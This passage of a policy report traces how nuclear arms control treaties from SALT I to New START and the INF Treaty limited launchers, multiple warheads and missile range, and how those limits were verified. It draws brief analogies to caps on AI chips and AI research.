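The Soviet Union could go from 740 submarine launchers to 950 only by dismantling 210 older launchers on land or at sea, so its total would not rise. The United States could add 54 submarine launchers under the same rule.

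The Soviet ceilings were higher because the Soviet Union was still building, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles. The White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) point out that the Soviets were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. As with the Washington ratios, unequal numbers were hard to defend at home. One American official predicted that most of the public would respond, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

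Each side would use national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other sensors) to verify the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide launchers from them. The agreement did not cover mobile land-based launchers, which can move between photographs. The American delegation withdrew its proposal to ban them and stated only that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

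The agreement also contained some qualitative limits, but these too concerned the launcher. Neither side could enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent, or convert a silo for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile. The delegations never agreed on what counted as heavy. Making a silo 15 per cent wider and deeper increases its volume by 52 per cent, so the limits left room for much larger missiles, which can carry more warheads.

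### The weapon that the ceiling missed

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target. President Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, partly as insurance against a Soviet system for shooting down missiles. Such a system might stop a few warheads, but MIRVs could outnumber its interceptors. They also let the United States cheaply cover more targets with missiles it already owned.

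MIRVs, however, gave an advantage to whoever fired first. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each silo it destroys. If every missile has three, 100 missiles can aim a warhead at each of 300 silos. With enough accuracy, the attacker's 300 warheads destroy 900. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every land-based launcher in the United States.

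The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia a few days later, and the two governments did not begin the arms talks they had been about to open. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the preparations, believes President Johnson would otherwise have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

Nixon took office in January 1969 and needed most of the year to settle his position, while MIRV tests continued. By June the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and planned another 21 over the next twelve months. In April, Senator Edward Brooke had urged Nixon to propose to the Soviets an immediate moratorium on testing. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options.

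Smith wanted to go further and stop the competition where it stood by freezing launchers and banning MIRVs, mobile missiles and missile defences. He warned that if negotiators leave some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". This had happened with cruisers in the 1920s.

Nixon dismissed Smith's plan as a gimmick at a meeting in June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. But he asked why the United States should not stop testing for a year. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that the military was not yet satisfied with its MIRVs and that a halt would leave it with single warheads. Nixon let the tests continue. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, he did not allow Smith's delegation to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

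### Two offers that did not fit

In March 1970 Nixon asked for four negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*). The State Department's political-military bureau preferred that option, advising in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best.

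Both sides proposed banning multiple warheads once negotiations began in Vienna in April, but their proposals had little in common beyond the ban on deployment.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each offer favored the side that made it. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so under its own terms it could have kept making and storing MIRVs, while the Soviet Union could not have developed any. Under the Soviet terms, the Soviet Union could have tested until it caught up, while the United States would have had to close its production line. The United States also could not have verified a ban on production, which happens indoors, without inspectors, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

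Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna, and that Kissinger added on-site inspection because he knew the Soviets would reject it. Nixon had told Kissinger the previous October that MIRVs were the only issue on which he really wanted to hold firm, which supports this reading. Soviet intentions are harder to establish. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Michael Krepon suspects that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and arranged the talks to avoid a ban.

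The Soviet delegation repeated its offer in November 1970, after the Americans had completed their tests. The General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside arms control experts led by the lawyer and former official John McCloy, thought this might be the last chance for a ban. It asked Nixon in a letter of 1 December to propose a temporary standstill, in which the Soviet Union would stop flight tests and the United States would accept some restraint on deployment while the two sides explored a permanent ban.

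In his reply to the letter (1970), Kissinger doubted that the Soviet proposal was serious. He wrote that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" and that Soviet deployment of MIRVs might already have started. But the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs only in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, so there was more time to stop the Soviet programme than either Kissinger or the committee thought.

### Could a ban have been checked?

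The American government said it required inspectors because it could not otherwise verify a ban. This was true of missiles already in their silos, but much less true of flight tests, which take place in the open over long distances. American intelligence had already concluded in a July 1968 estimate that the United States could detect MIRV tests but could not tell which deployed missiles had MIRVs.

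McCloy's committee reached the same conclusion. Its members included Dean Rusk, Secretary of State under Johnson, and the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. They reported in June 1970 that on-site inspection would add very little to American confidence that the Soviets were observing a MIRV ban. In December they added that the United States had never offered a ban on flight tests without inspection. So nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would accept one. Kissinger's own scientific advisers also thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban safely without inspectors.

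A ban on testing multiple warheads would have needed careful drafting. *Memorandum From Frank Perez of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* summarised an interagency panel's work on such a ban in July 1969. The ban would have to cover manoeuvring warheads, the mechanisms that release several warheads from one missile, and every kind of multiple warhead, including those that could not be aimed separately. It would help if both sides tested only on agreed ranges at times announced beforehand, and kept broadcasting the radio data that a missile sends back in flight. The panel also saw some risk that a state could develop a release mechanism under cover of its space programme, by launching several satellites into orbit on one rocket.

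Military officials raised objections that were harder to resolve through treaty wording. When Smith asked the National Security Council whether the United States would see the Soviets' "confidence firings", the repeated launches that show a weapon is reliable, Wheeler replied that the Soviets could test MIRVs on a shorter-range missile. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought a test ban would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union. In a record released by the National Reconnaissance Office, he said that Congress would never pay for secret tests and that the Soviet government faced no such restriction.

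Some cheating was therefore possible, but it would have mattered only if it produced warheads accurate and reliable enough to destroy hundreds of silos. A few disguised tests probably could not do that. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told the same council meeting that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his satellites searched, but he thought the United States could probably still give timely warning of any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. His assessment comes close to meeting the Cold War standard for verification that Miller describes.

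The Soviets had already tested the SS-9 with three warheads, and American officials disagreed about whether these tests amounted to a working MIRV. If they did, a ban would come too late. The committee argued that the existing three-warhead SS-9 was not accurate enough to threaten silos, so a halt in testing would freeze the Soviet programme at a primitive stage. The Soviet Union did not test true MIRVs until 1973, so the committee was right that there was still time for a ban. A ban on production and deployment could not have been verified, but the evidence from the time suggests that a ban on flight tests could have been.

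### Kissinger's explanation and the historians'

Kissinger came to regret the outcome, telling reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the implications of a "MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. In a later essay for Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he wrote that MIRVs had doomed the SALT approach, and gave three reasons for having gone ahead with them. MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding when the Soviet missile force was growing quickly. The administration doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. The Soviets had also ignored American hints about a ban.

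The first reason fits the record well. Krepon notes that Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and Congress was unwilling to pay for an American equivalent. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, later gave much the same explanation. The other two reasons are weaker, because Smith's agency had warned in 1969 about accurate Soviet MIRVs, and Nixon had forbidden his delegation to explore Soviet views on MIRVs in Helsinki.

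Krepon argues that Kissinger did think through the consequences of multiple warheads (MIRVs). In his view, every important participant knew that warhead numbers would rise sharply and that land-based missiles would become vulnerable, and Nixon and Kissinger accepted this as better than giving up MIRVs. Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger made a mistake, because they expected American technology to restore nuclear superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would catch up.

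Cameron is more sympathetic. He argues that American leaders used arms control to contain several political dangers, including the spread of nuclear weapons to allies such as West Germany. The United States had promised to defend these allies and needed them to believe it. A technological lead helped to reassure them, and to win over conservatives and the Pentagon at home, even if its military value was doubtful. On this account, leaving MIRVs uncapped was part of what made an agreement possible. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

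The need to overwhelm missile defences was a main public justification for MIRVs. In late 1970, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, some officials and outside experts favoured limiting defences first, so that neither side would feel pressure to build more offensive weapons to get past them. The treaty on missile defences, signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, allowed each side only two sites. The United States still went on deploying MIRVs. It also wanted them to offset the growing Soviet missile force and to hit more targets, and limiting defences affected neither aim.

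### More warheads on the same launchers

A cap on launchers limits warheads only if the number of warheads per launcher is fixed. The table multiplies the 1972 launcher totals, before any replacements, by one, three and ten warheads per missile.

| Warheads per missile | United States (1,710 launchers) | Soviet Union (2,347 launchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| 3 | 5,130 | 7,041 |
| 10 | 17,100 | 23,470 |

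Every row complies with the agreement, and satellite counts of silos and submarines would be the same for each. Similarly, better algorithms could increase AI capabilities without breaching a cap that counts only AI chips.

The two forces started near the top row. For mid-1969, Smith's report gives 1,577 ready missile warheads for the United States, slightly fewer than its 1,710 launchers because the count left out missiles on submarines not available for immediate use. It gives 1,286 warheads for the Soviet Union, which had about 1,260 launchers. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote that the 1,710 missiles permitted to the United States added up to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. He presumably included MIRVs that the Americans were still installing.

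The limit on launchers worked almost perfectly. In November 1978 the two governments agreed on official launcher counts, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The United States still had 1,710 launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, but 1,046 of them now held missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had 2,348 launchers, one more than the total in the table, and 704 of them held missiles with MIRVs. It had replaced about 210 launchers on land with 210 on submarines, as the replacement rule required.

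After 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles alone. Starting from about 1,600, the force would have reached roughly 7,000 by 1985 at that rate, more than four times as many warheads on fewer launchers. Some American intelligence projections for the mid-1980s were far too high. They ran as high as 14,000, which would have been ten for each of the 1,398 Soviet land-based launchers. Krepon notes that MIRVs eventually took the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

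### When a test ban stops working

A flight-test ban can limit MIRVs because armed forces will not rely on an untested weapon in war. As long as a state has not tested MIRVs, its rival can be fairly sure that it has no reliable ones in its silos. After a successful series of tests, a halt in testing no longer gives that assurance. Perez warned Kissinger in a July 1969 memorandum that if the Soviets developed a MIRV before a ban began, the United States would have little chance of finding out how many missiles carried it without "highly intrusive on-site inspections".

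The ban had to reassure both sides, so it became harder to achieve once one side had finished testing. After the summer of 1970, a halt in American tests would have given the Soviet Union little reassurance, so it needed a ban on production and deployment as well. The standstill that McCloy's committee proposed in December 1970 might still have worked for a time, because the Americans could watch for Soviet tests, and Perez thought it would be extremely difficult for the United States to deploy MIRVs in secret. But the United States would have had to hold back a weapon that was ready for use.

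By 1973 the American government wanted a freeze after all. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* includes an option that would have barred MIRVs from all Soviet land-based missiles while preserving the American advantage. Kissinger took a proposal of this kind to Brezhnev in May, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Soviet MIRV tests began that summer. Later negotiators could no longer infer from a lack of tests that a missile had only one warhead, so they had to use counting rules and eventually inspectors.

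## How did later treaties limit warheads per missile, and did the limits last?

Between 1979 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed four treaties that dealt with multiple warheads in some detail. Neither side could see inside the other's missiles, so negotiators first classified each missile by how its owner had tested it. Later they assigned each type an agreed number of warheads, and eventually inspectors counted the warheads on the missiles themselves. The parties mostly kept to the limits, but two of the treaties, SALT II and START II, never entered into force, and the last of the four expired in February 2026.

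### Counting a missile by its tests

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set a ceiling on the total number of long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and lower ceilings on MIRVed weapons within that total. The table compares these ceilings with the forces each side declared that day, using the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

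| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles on land | 820 | 550 | 608 |

Only the overall ceiling required cuts. The Soviet Union had to give up 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 33. The ceilings on MIRVs allowed increases, and the Soviet Union could still have added 212 land-based MIRVed missiles.

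The gap of 120 between the second and third ceilings was a political bargain. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977 that the United States could use the extra 120 for bombers with cruise missiles. He saw this as a balance against the very large Soviet missiles. Gromyko wanted a gap of only 70, but the treaty adopted Carter's figure.

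To apply these ceilings, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs. The negotiators agreed that if a type of missile had ever flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as MIRVed, even if its owner had also tested it with a single warhead. A matching rule covered launchers, so one test could make a whole class of silos count as launchers of MIRVed missiles. These rules could overstate how many MIRVed missiles a side had, but they relied on flight tests, which the other side could watch.

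The hardest case was 180 Soviet silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé told Henry Kissinger in 1976 that all 180 were the type the Americans associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence on how many held each. The Soviets said that most held missiles without MIRVs, and wanted the two fields treated as a special case. The United States would then have had to trust the Soviet figure for up to 180 launchers, more than a fifth of the eventual ceiling of 820.

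Gromyko told Carter that the problem was artificial, because American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible features. In *The Faces of Verification* (1977), the Rand Corporation analyst Robert Perry likewise saw no question that national technical means could distinguish MIRVed missiles from similar single-warhead ones. Iklé's memorandum suggests that they could not do so at these two fields. Gromyko still agreed to count all 180 silos as MIRVed, though he called the decision painful. He linked it to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on fitting MIRVs to heavy missiles.

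The treaty's agreed interpretations named the two places and included a rule to prevent another such dispute. Any launchers for MIRVed missiles that either side later built or converted had to look different on the outside from other launchers. The negotiators treated aircraft similarly. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 tanker aircraft, which were versions of a bomber, so that an observer could see they could not be used as bombers.

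### A maximum for each type

A ceiling on MIRVed missiles does not limit how many warheads each one carries, so SALT II capped each existing type of land-based missile at the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. For Soviet missiles, this was four on the SS-17, six on the SS-19 and ten on the SS-18. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven, but the United States had deployed it with no more than three and promised not to exceed that number. The treaty allowed up to fourteen on submarine-launched missiles.

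The negotiators also tried to stop states from practising the release of extra warheads without actually releasing them. A missile with MIRVs manoeuvres to aim each warhead before releasing it. Under SALT II, every such manoeuvre in a test counted as a warhead, even if the missile released nothing. The parties also agreed not to fit existing types of MIRVed missile with lighter warheads than those they had already tested, since lighter warheads would have made room for more.

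These limits allowed very large forces. Gromyko confirmed that the Soviet Union would have no more than 308 heavy missiles. If each of these carried ten warheads, the other 512 permitted MIRVed missiles on land carried six each, and the remaining 578 land-based launchers held one each, the total would have been about 6,700 warheads. The Soviet Union was already on course to have about that many land-based warheads by 1985, so the caps would hardly have slowed its buildup, though they did rule out the most alarming American projections.

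### When is a missile new?

A cap on warheads for each existing missile type does little if a state can replace that type with a new one. Carter raised a related problem with Gromyko. A state could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs already tested on another missile. Gromyko asked since when the United States was "a technically underdeveloped country". He had always understood that American sensors could recognise a MIRV test.

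Carter wanted to stop the testing of all new land-based missiles, apart from a few that each side might name. The two sides eventually agreed to allow one new type each, which had to be a light missile with at most ten warheads. They then had to decide how much an old missile could change before it counted as new. Under SALT II, a missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages or its kind of propellant (liquid or solid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent.

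Throw-weight is the weight of everything a missile delivers: the warheads, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. It mattered more than length or diameter because it indicates how many warheads a missile could carry. It was also harder to measure, since neither side disclosed it. The Americans had to calculate it from the missile's behaviour in flight and the data it radioed back (telemetry).

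The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 in 1982 and declared it as its one new type. Early in 1983 it began testing another missile, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's, and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

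The Federation of American Scientists gives the American claim as twice the throw-weight, not one and a half times. If either figure was roughly right, the SS-25 was well over the threshold and the Soviet explanation was false. But the gap between the figures shows how rough the estimates could be, and judging a closer case against a 5 per cent threshold would have required much better ones. Moscow could have helped its argument by publishing the specifications of both missiles, but it did not.

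SALT II also required the warhead on certain single-warhead missiles to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight, because a missile that can lift two such warheads might one day carry two. In the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), President Reagan found that the SS-25 was a prohibited new type of missile. He added that even if it were an old type, as the Soviets maintained, its warhead was too light to meet the throw-weight rule.

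The Soviet Union made the dispute worse by encrypting much of the telemetry from its missile tests, especially those of the SS-25. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification. The Washington Post notes that American officials accepted in both 1979 and 1986 that deciding when it did so was a "judgment call". According to *SALT Shakers*, a magazine article from the period, the wording was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more precise rule would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, suspected that the Soviets encrypted more once it was clear the United States would not ratify the treaty.

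The rule against new types did not distinguish between missiles that made a first strike more tempting and missiles that made it less so. By the American count, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by June 1986. These were single-warhead missiles on trucks, which are hard to hit and of little use for a first strike against silos. The undisputed new type, the SS-24, carried ten warheads. The United States likewise used its own allowance for a ten-warhead missile, the MX, and was designing a second new missile, the single-warhead Midgetman, which it had not yet tested.

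The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended SALT II's already poor chances in the Senate. Both governments still said they would observe the treaty, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they did so until 1986, a year after it would have expired. When Reagan gave up the limits, he cited the SS-25, Soviet encryption of missile test data, and an excess of Soviet launchers and bombers. Earle thought the rule on new types was only ever a gesture towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

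### START I's agreed numbers

In *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on START I as a junior official and later led the American team for New START, sees MIRVs as the main reason the two sides moved from limiting launchers to reducing warheads. START I, signed in July 1991, capped attributed warheads at 6,000 and deployed missiles and bombers at 1,600. The text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* also sets lower limits within these caps, including 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,540 on heavy ones.

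Attribution replaced SALT II's yes-or-no classification with an agreed number of warheads for every missile of an existing type, such as ten for each SS-18. A new type was counted as carrying the largest number its owner had tested it with. The negotiators also set a minimum for most new types, to stop a state from lowering the count by testing a big missile with few warheads. The minimum was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest warhead, rounded down.

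*Bulava has six warheads* (2006) reports that Russia declared its Bulava submarine missile in January 2006 with six warheads and a throw-weight of 1,150 kilograms. Forty per cent of that throw-weight is 460 kilograms, enough for four warheads of 100 kilograms each. If the missile's lightest warhead had weighed 100 kilograms (an assumed figure), Russia would have had to declare at least four, even if it had tested the missile with only one or two.

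The number of warheads attributed to a bomber was often lower than the number it could carry. The United States could equip a bomber with up to twenty long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but each of the first 150 such bombers counted as only ten warheads. Those 150 bombers could have carried 3,000 cruise missiles while counting as only 1,500 of the 6,000 warheads. A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead. The 6,000 was therefore an accounting total that could differ a good deal from the number of weapons on missiles and aircraft.

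A state could lower a missile's attributed number by removing warheads, but neither side could cut its total by more than 1,250 this way, and the SS-18's number was fixed at ten. The United States also had to destroy the warhead platform on each Minuteman III it reduced and install a smaller one. Without such rules, a state could have claimed credit for removing warheads it could put back fairly quickly.

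The negotiators dealt with the SS-25 problem by agreeing on the throw-weight of each existing missile type and recording it, to the nearest 50 kilograms according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. They let an existing type's throw-weight grow by up to 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under SALT II, and limited the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons.

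START I also settled the dispute over telemetry. Each party had to broadcast all the measurements from its missile tests and hand over the recordings, with the data needed to interpret them. The treaty prohibited encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that carried the data back to the ground privately. Each side could make exceptions for up to eleven tests a year. Outside those exceptions, any encryption was a violation, whereas under SALT II the Americans had to show that it impeded verification.

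As a last check, inspectors compared the weapons at bases with the declared data. They did not have to establish exactly how many warheads a missile carried, so a missile with an attributed number of ten passed whether it carried ten warheads or three.

START I entered into force in 1994, and Gottemoeller credits it with reducing each side's deployed warheads from about 12,000 to 6,000. The parties completed the reductions in 2001, and the treaty expired in December 2009.

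### The ban that never took effect

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. Among other cuts, it would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, the measure closest to what Gerard Smith had wanted in 1969. It would still have allowed them on submarine missiles, because an attacker gains nothing by striking first at a submarine it cannot find.

The ban applied equally to both countries but would have burdened Russia more, because the United States had put more of its MIRVs at sea. In 2005, Russia declared 2,436 warheads attributed to its land-based missiles, 2,090 of them on MIRVed missiles, according to data published by the Acronym Institute. Russia would have had to scrap or convert those MIRVed missiles, then either build many single-warhead ones or accept a much smaller force on land.

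In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed an agreement in New York that gave Russia more time to carry out START II. The same day they signed agreements on how the 1972 treaty on missile defences applied to newer systems. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000 on the condition that the United States ratify the 1997 agreements, but the Senate never voted on them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

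The prospect of an opponent's missile defences made MIRVs harder to give up, as it had in the United States in the 1960s. Verification had little to do with the limits' failure, since START I inspectors were already looking under missiles' nose cones to count warheads.

### Counting the actual load

A short 2002 treaty limited deployed warheads to about 2,200 but relied on START I for verification. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), the treaty set limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

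Gottemoeller explains that the negotiators deliberately gave up START I's counting rule for missiles. Each side instead declared how many warheads its deployed missiles carried. Inspectors then chose a missile at a base and counted the objects on its front end, separating warheads from decoys and other non-nuclear objects. Each bomber, however, counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry.

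The treaty allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If a fifth of a country's missiles had carried an extra warhead, inspectors checking ten missiles at random would have had about an 11 per cent chance of missing all the overloaded ones. If only one missile in fifty had carried an extra warhead, that chance would have been about 82 per cent. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting large violations than small ones, and large violations matter more.

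New START limited each side to a total of 1,550 warheads but did not limit how many a missile could carry, so a state could put ten on one missile and one on another. After three decades of rules about types and maximum loads, the two sides had returned to a purely quantitative limit on warheads. They could do this because inspectors could now check the count.

### One force under three treaties

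The Russian land-based force of 2005 shows how much the counting method matters. The second and fourth columns of the table come from data Russia declared under START I. The third column applies SALT II's type rule. The last column shows the New START count in a hypothetical case where Russia had removed half the warheads from every MIRVed missile.

| Missile | Deployed | SALT II: MIRVed missiles | START I: attributed warheads | New START: actual warheads, at half load |
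|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-25 | 306 | 0 | 306 | 306 |
| Topol-M | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| SS-19 | 140 | 140 | 840 | 420 |
| SS-18 | 110 | 110 | 1,100 | 550 |
| SS-24 | 15 | 15 | 150 | 75 |
| Total | 611 | 265 | 2,436 | 1,391 |

Under SALT II, this force would have counted as 265 of the 820 MIRVed land-based missiles allowed, however many warheads they carried. Under START I, it counted as 2,436 warheads, and quietly removing half of them would not have changed that count. Under New START, the half-loaded force would have fitted within the 1,550 limit, leaving 159 warheads for submarines and bombers. Fully loaded, it would have exceeded the limit by 886.

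The START I figure is close to the largest number of warheads the force could carry, while the New START figure is the number it carries now. New START counted the deployed force more accurately, but it left out warheads that could be added later. In this example, Russia could have put back 1,045 warheads without building any new missiles. As Gottemoeller notes, warheads in storage did not count towards the limits because neither country has let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities.

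### The end of New START

The United States and Russia halted inspections by agreement in 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. They extended New START for five years in February 2021. Two years later, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, which stopped the exchange of data. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Vladimir Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France were brought into arms control talks. He said Russia would still keep to the central limits.

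Without inspections, the United States could no longer be sure that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report for 2024, which found that Russia was probably near the limit for much of that year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Satellites would have revealed a large build-up of launchers, but not a few extra warheads on existing missiles.

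In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea but never formally answered it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in the following weeks Trump called for a new and better treaty, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. A Russian spokesman confirmed reports that the two sides had discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, but American officials did not.

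The United States objected mostly to what New START left out. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained that it did not address Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons or the growth of China's arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. DiNanno also pointed out that the United States had reserve nuclear capacity it could deploy if the president ordered it.

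Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* cites analysts who expect that each side could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years. Two days before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that if the United States began a race to add warheads, Russia could sprint ahead.

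## Have limits on range, testing and research been verifiable?

Limits on the range and testing of weapons have been verifiable where tests produced something outsiders could measure, such as a missile's flight path or the tremor from an underground explosion. Governments still argued over the measurements for years. Treaties mostly left laboratory research alone. The main exception is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited research by controlling which machines Iran could build and where it could test them. These cases are the closest precedents in arms control for a cap on what AI systems can do or on AI research itself.

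### Banning a whole class of missiles

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They scrapped 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

A total ban is simpler to check than a ceiling because finding a single missile is enough to prove a violation. If a state may keep 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one has to account for all the others before calling it a violation. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), as published by the Arms Control Association, banned possession, production and flight tests of the missiles it covered, and required both sides to close the missiles' bases and destroy their launchers. A government that wanted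 to cheat would have had to hide missiles, vehicles and crews, and do without practice launches.

Each side could inspect the other's bases and storage sites up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end, for a maximum of 185 inspections over thirteen years. Inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. For the first few years, each side could also ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for mobile long-range missiles within six hours, so that satellites could see inside.

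The ban did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. The United States had to destroy the ground-launched version of its Tomahawk cruise missile but kept the ship-launched version. Both sides could also keep ground-launched missiles with ranges just under 500 kilometres, so the treaty's definition of range mattered a lot.

A new ballistic missile's range meant the greatest distance it had flown in a test, which the other side could observe. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet aircraft whose owner can end a test flight early, so the negotiators defined its range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Under this definition, a missile could break the treaty without ever flying 500 kilometres. The definition better described what the missile could do, but it made range much harder for an outsider to establish.

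### The missile that Russia said flew 480 kilometres

The most serious dispute under the INF Treaty concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and depended partly on an exception for testing. A state could test a naval cruise missile from land, at any range, if the launcher was fixed, was used only for tests, and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had made use of this. According to his statement, quoted in CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

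To prove this, the United States had to show that the missile on the fixed launcher was the 9M729 and not a naval missile. A photograph probably would not have been enough. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2015) compared shorter-range versions of the two missiles, which appeared identical, and inferred that the 9M729 probably looked the same as the naval missile from the outside.

Inspectors could not help either, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 after thirteen years. The State Department found Russia in violation in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By The Insider's count, American officials raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times.

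In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch container to foreign journalists and officers in Moscow. A Russian general said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The Hindu reported that the United States had already rejected what it called a static display, because looking at the missile would not show whether it broke the treaty. The objection was sound, since range depends on the fuel inside and how fast the engine burns it.

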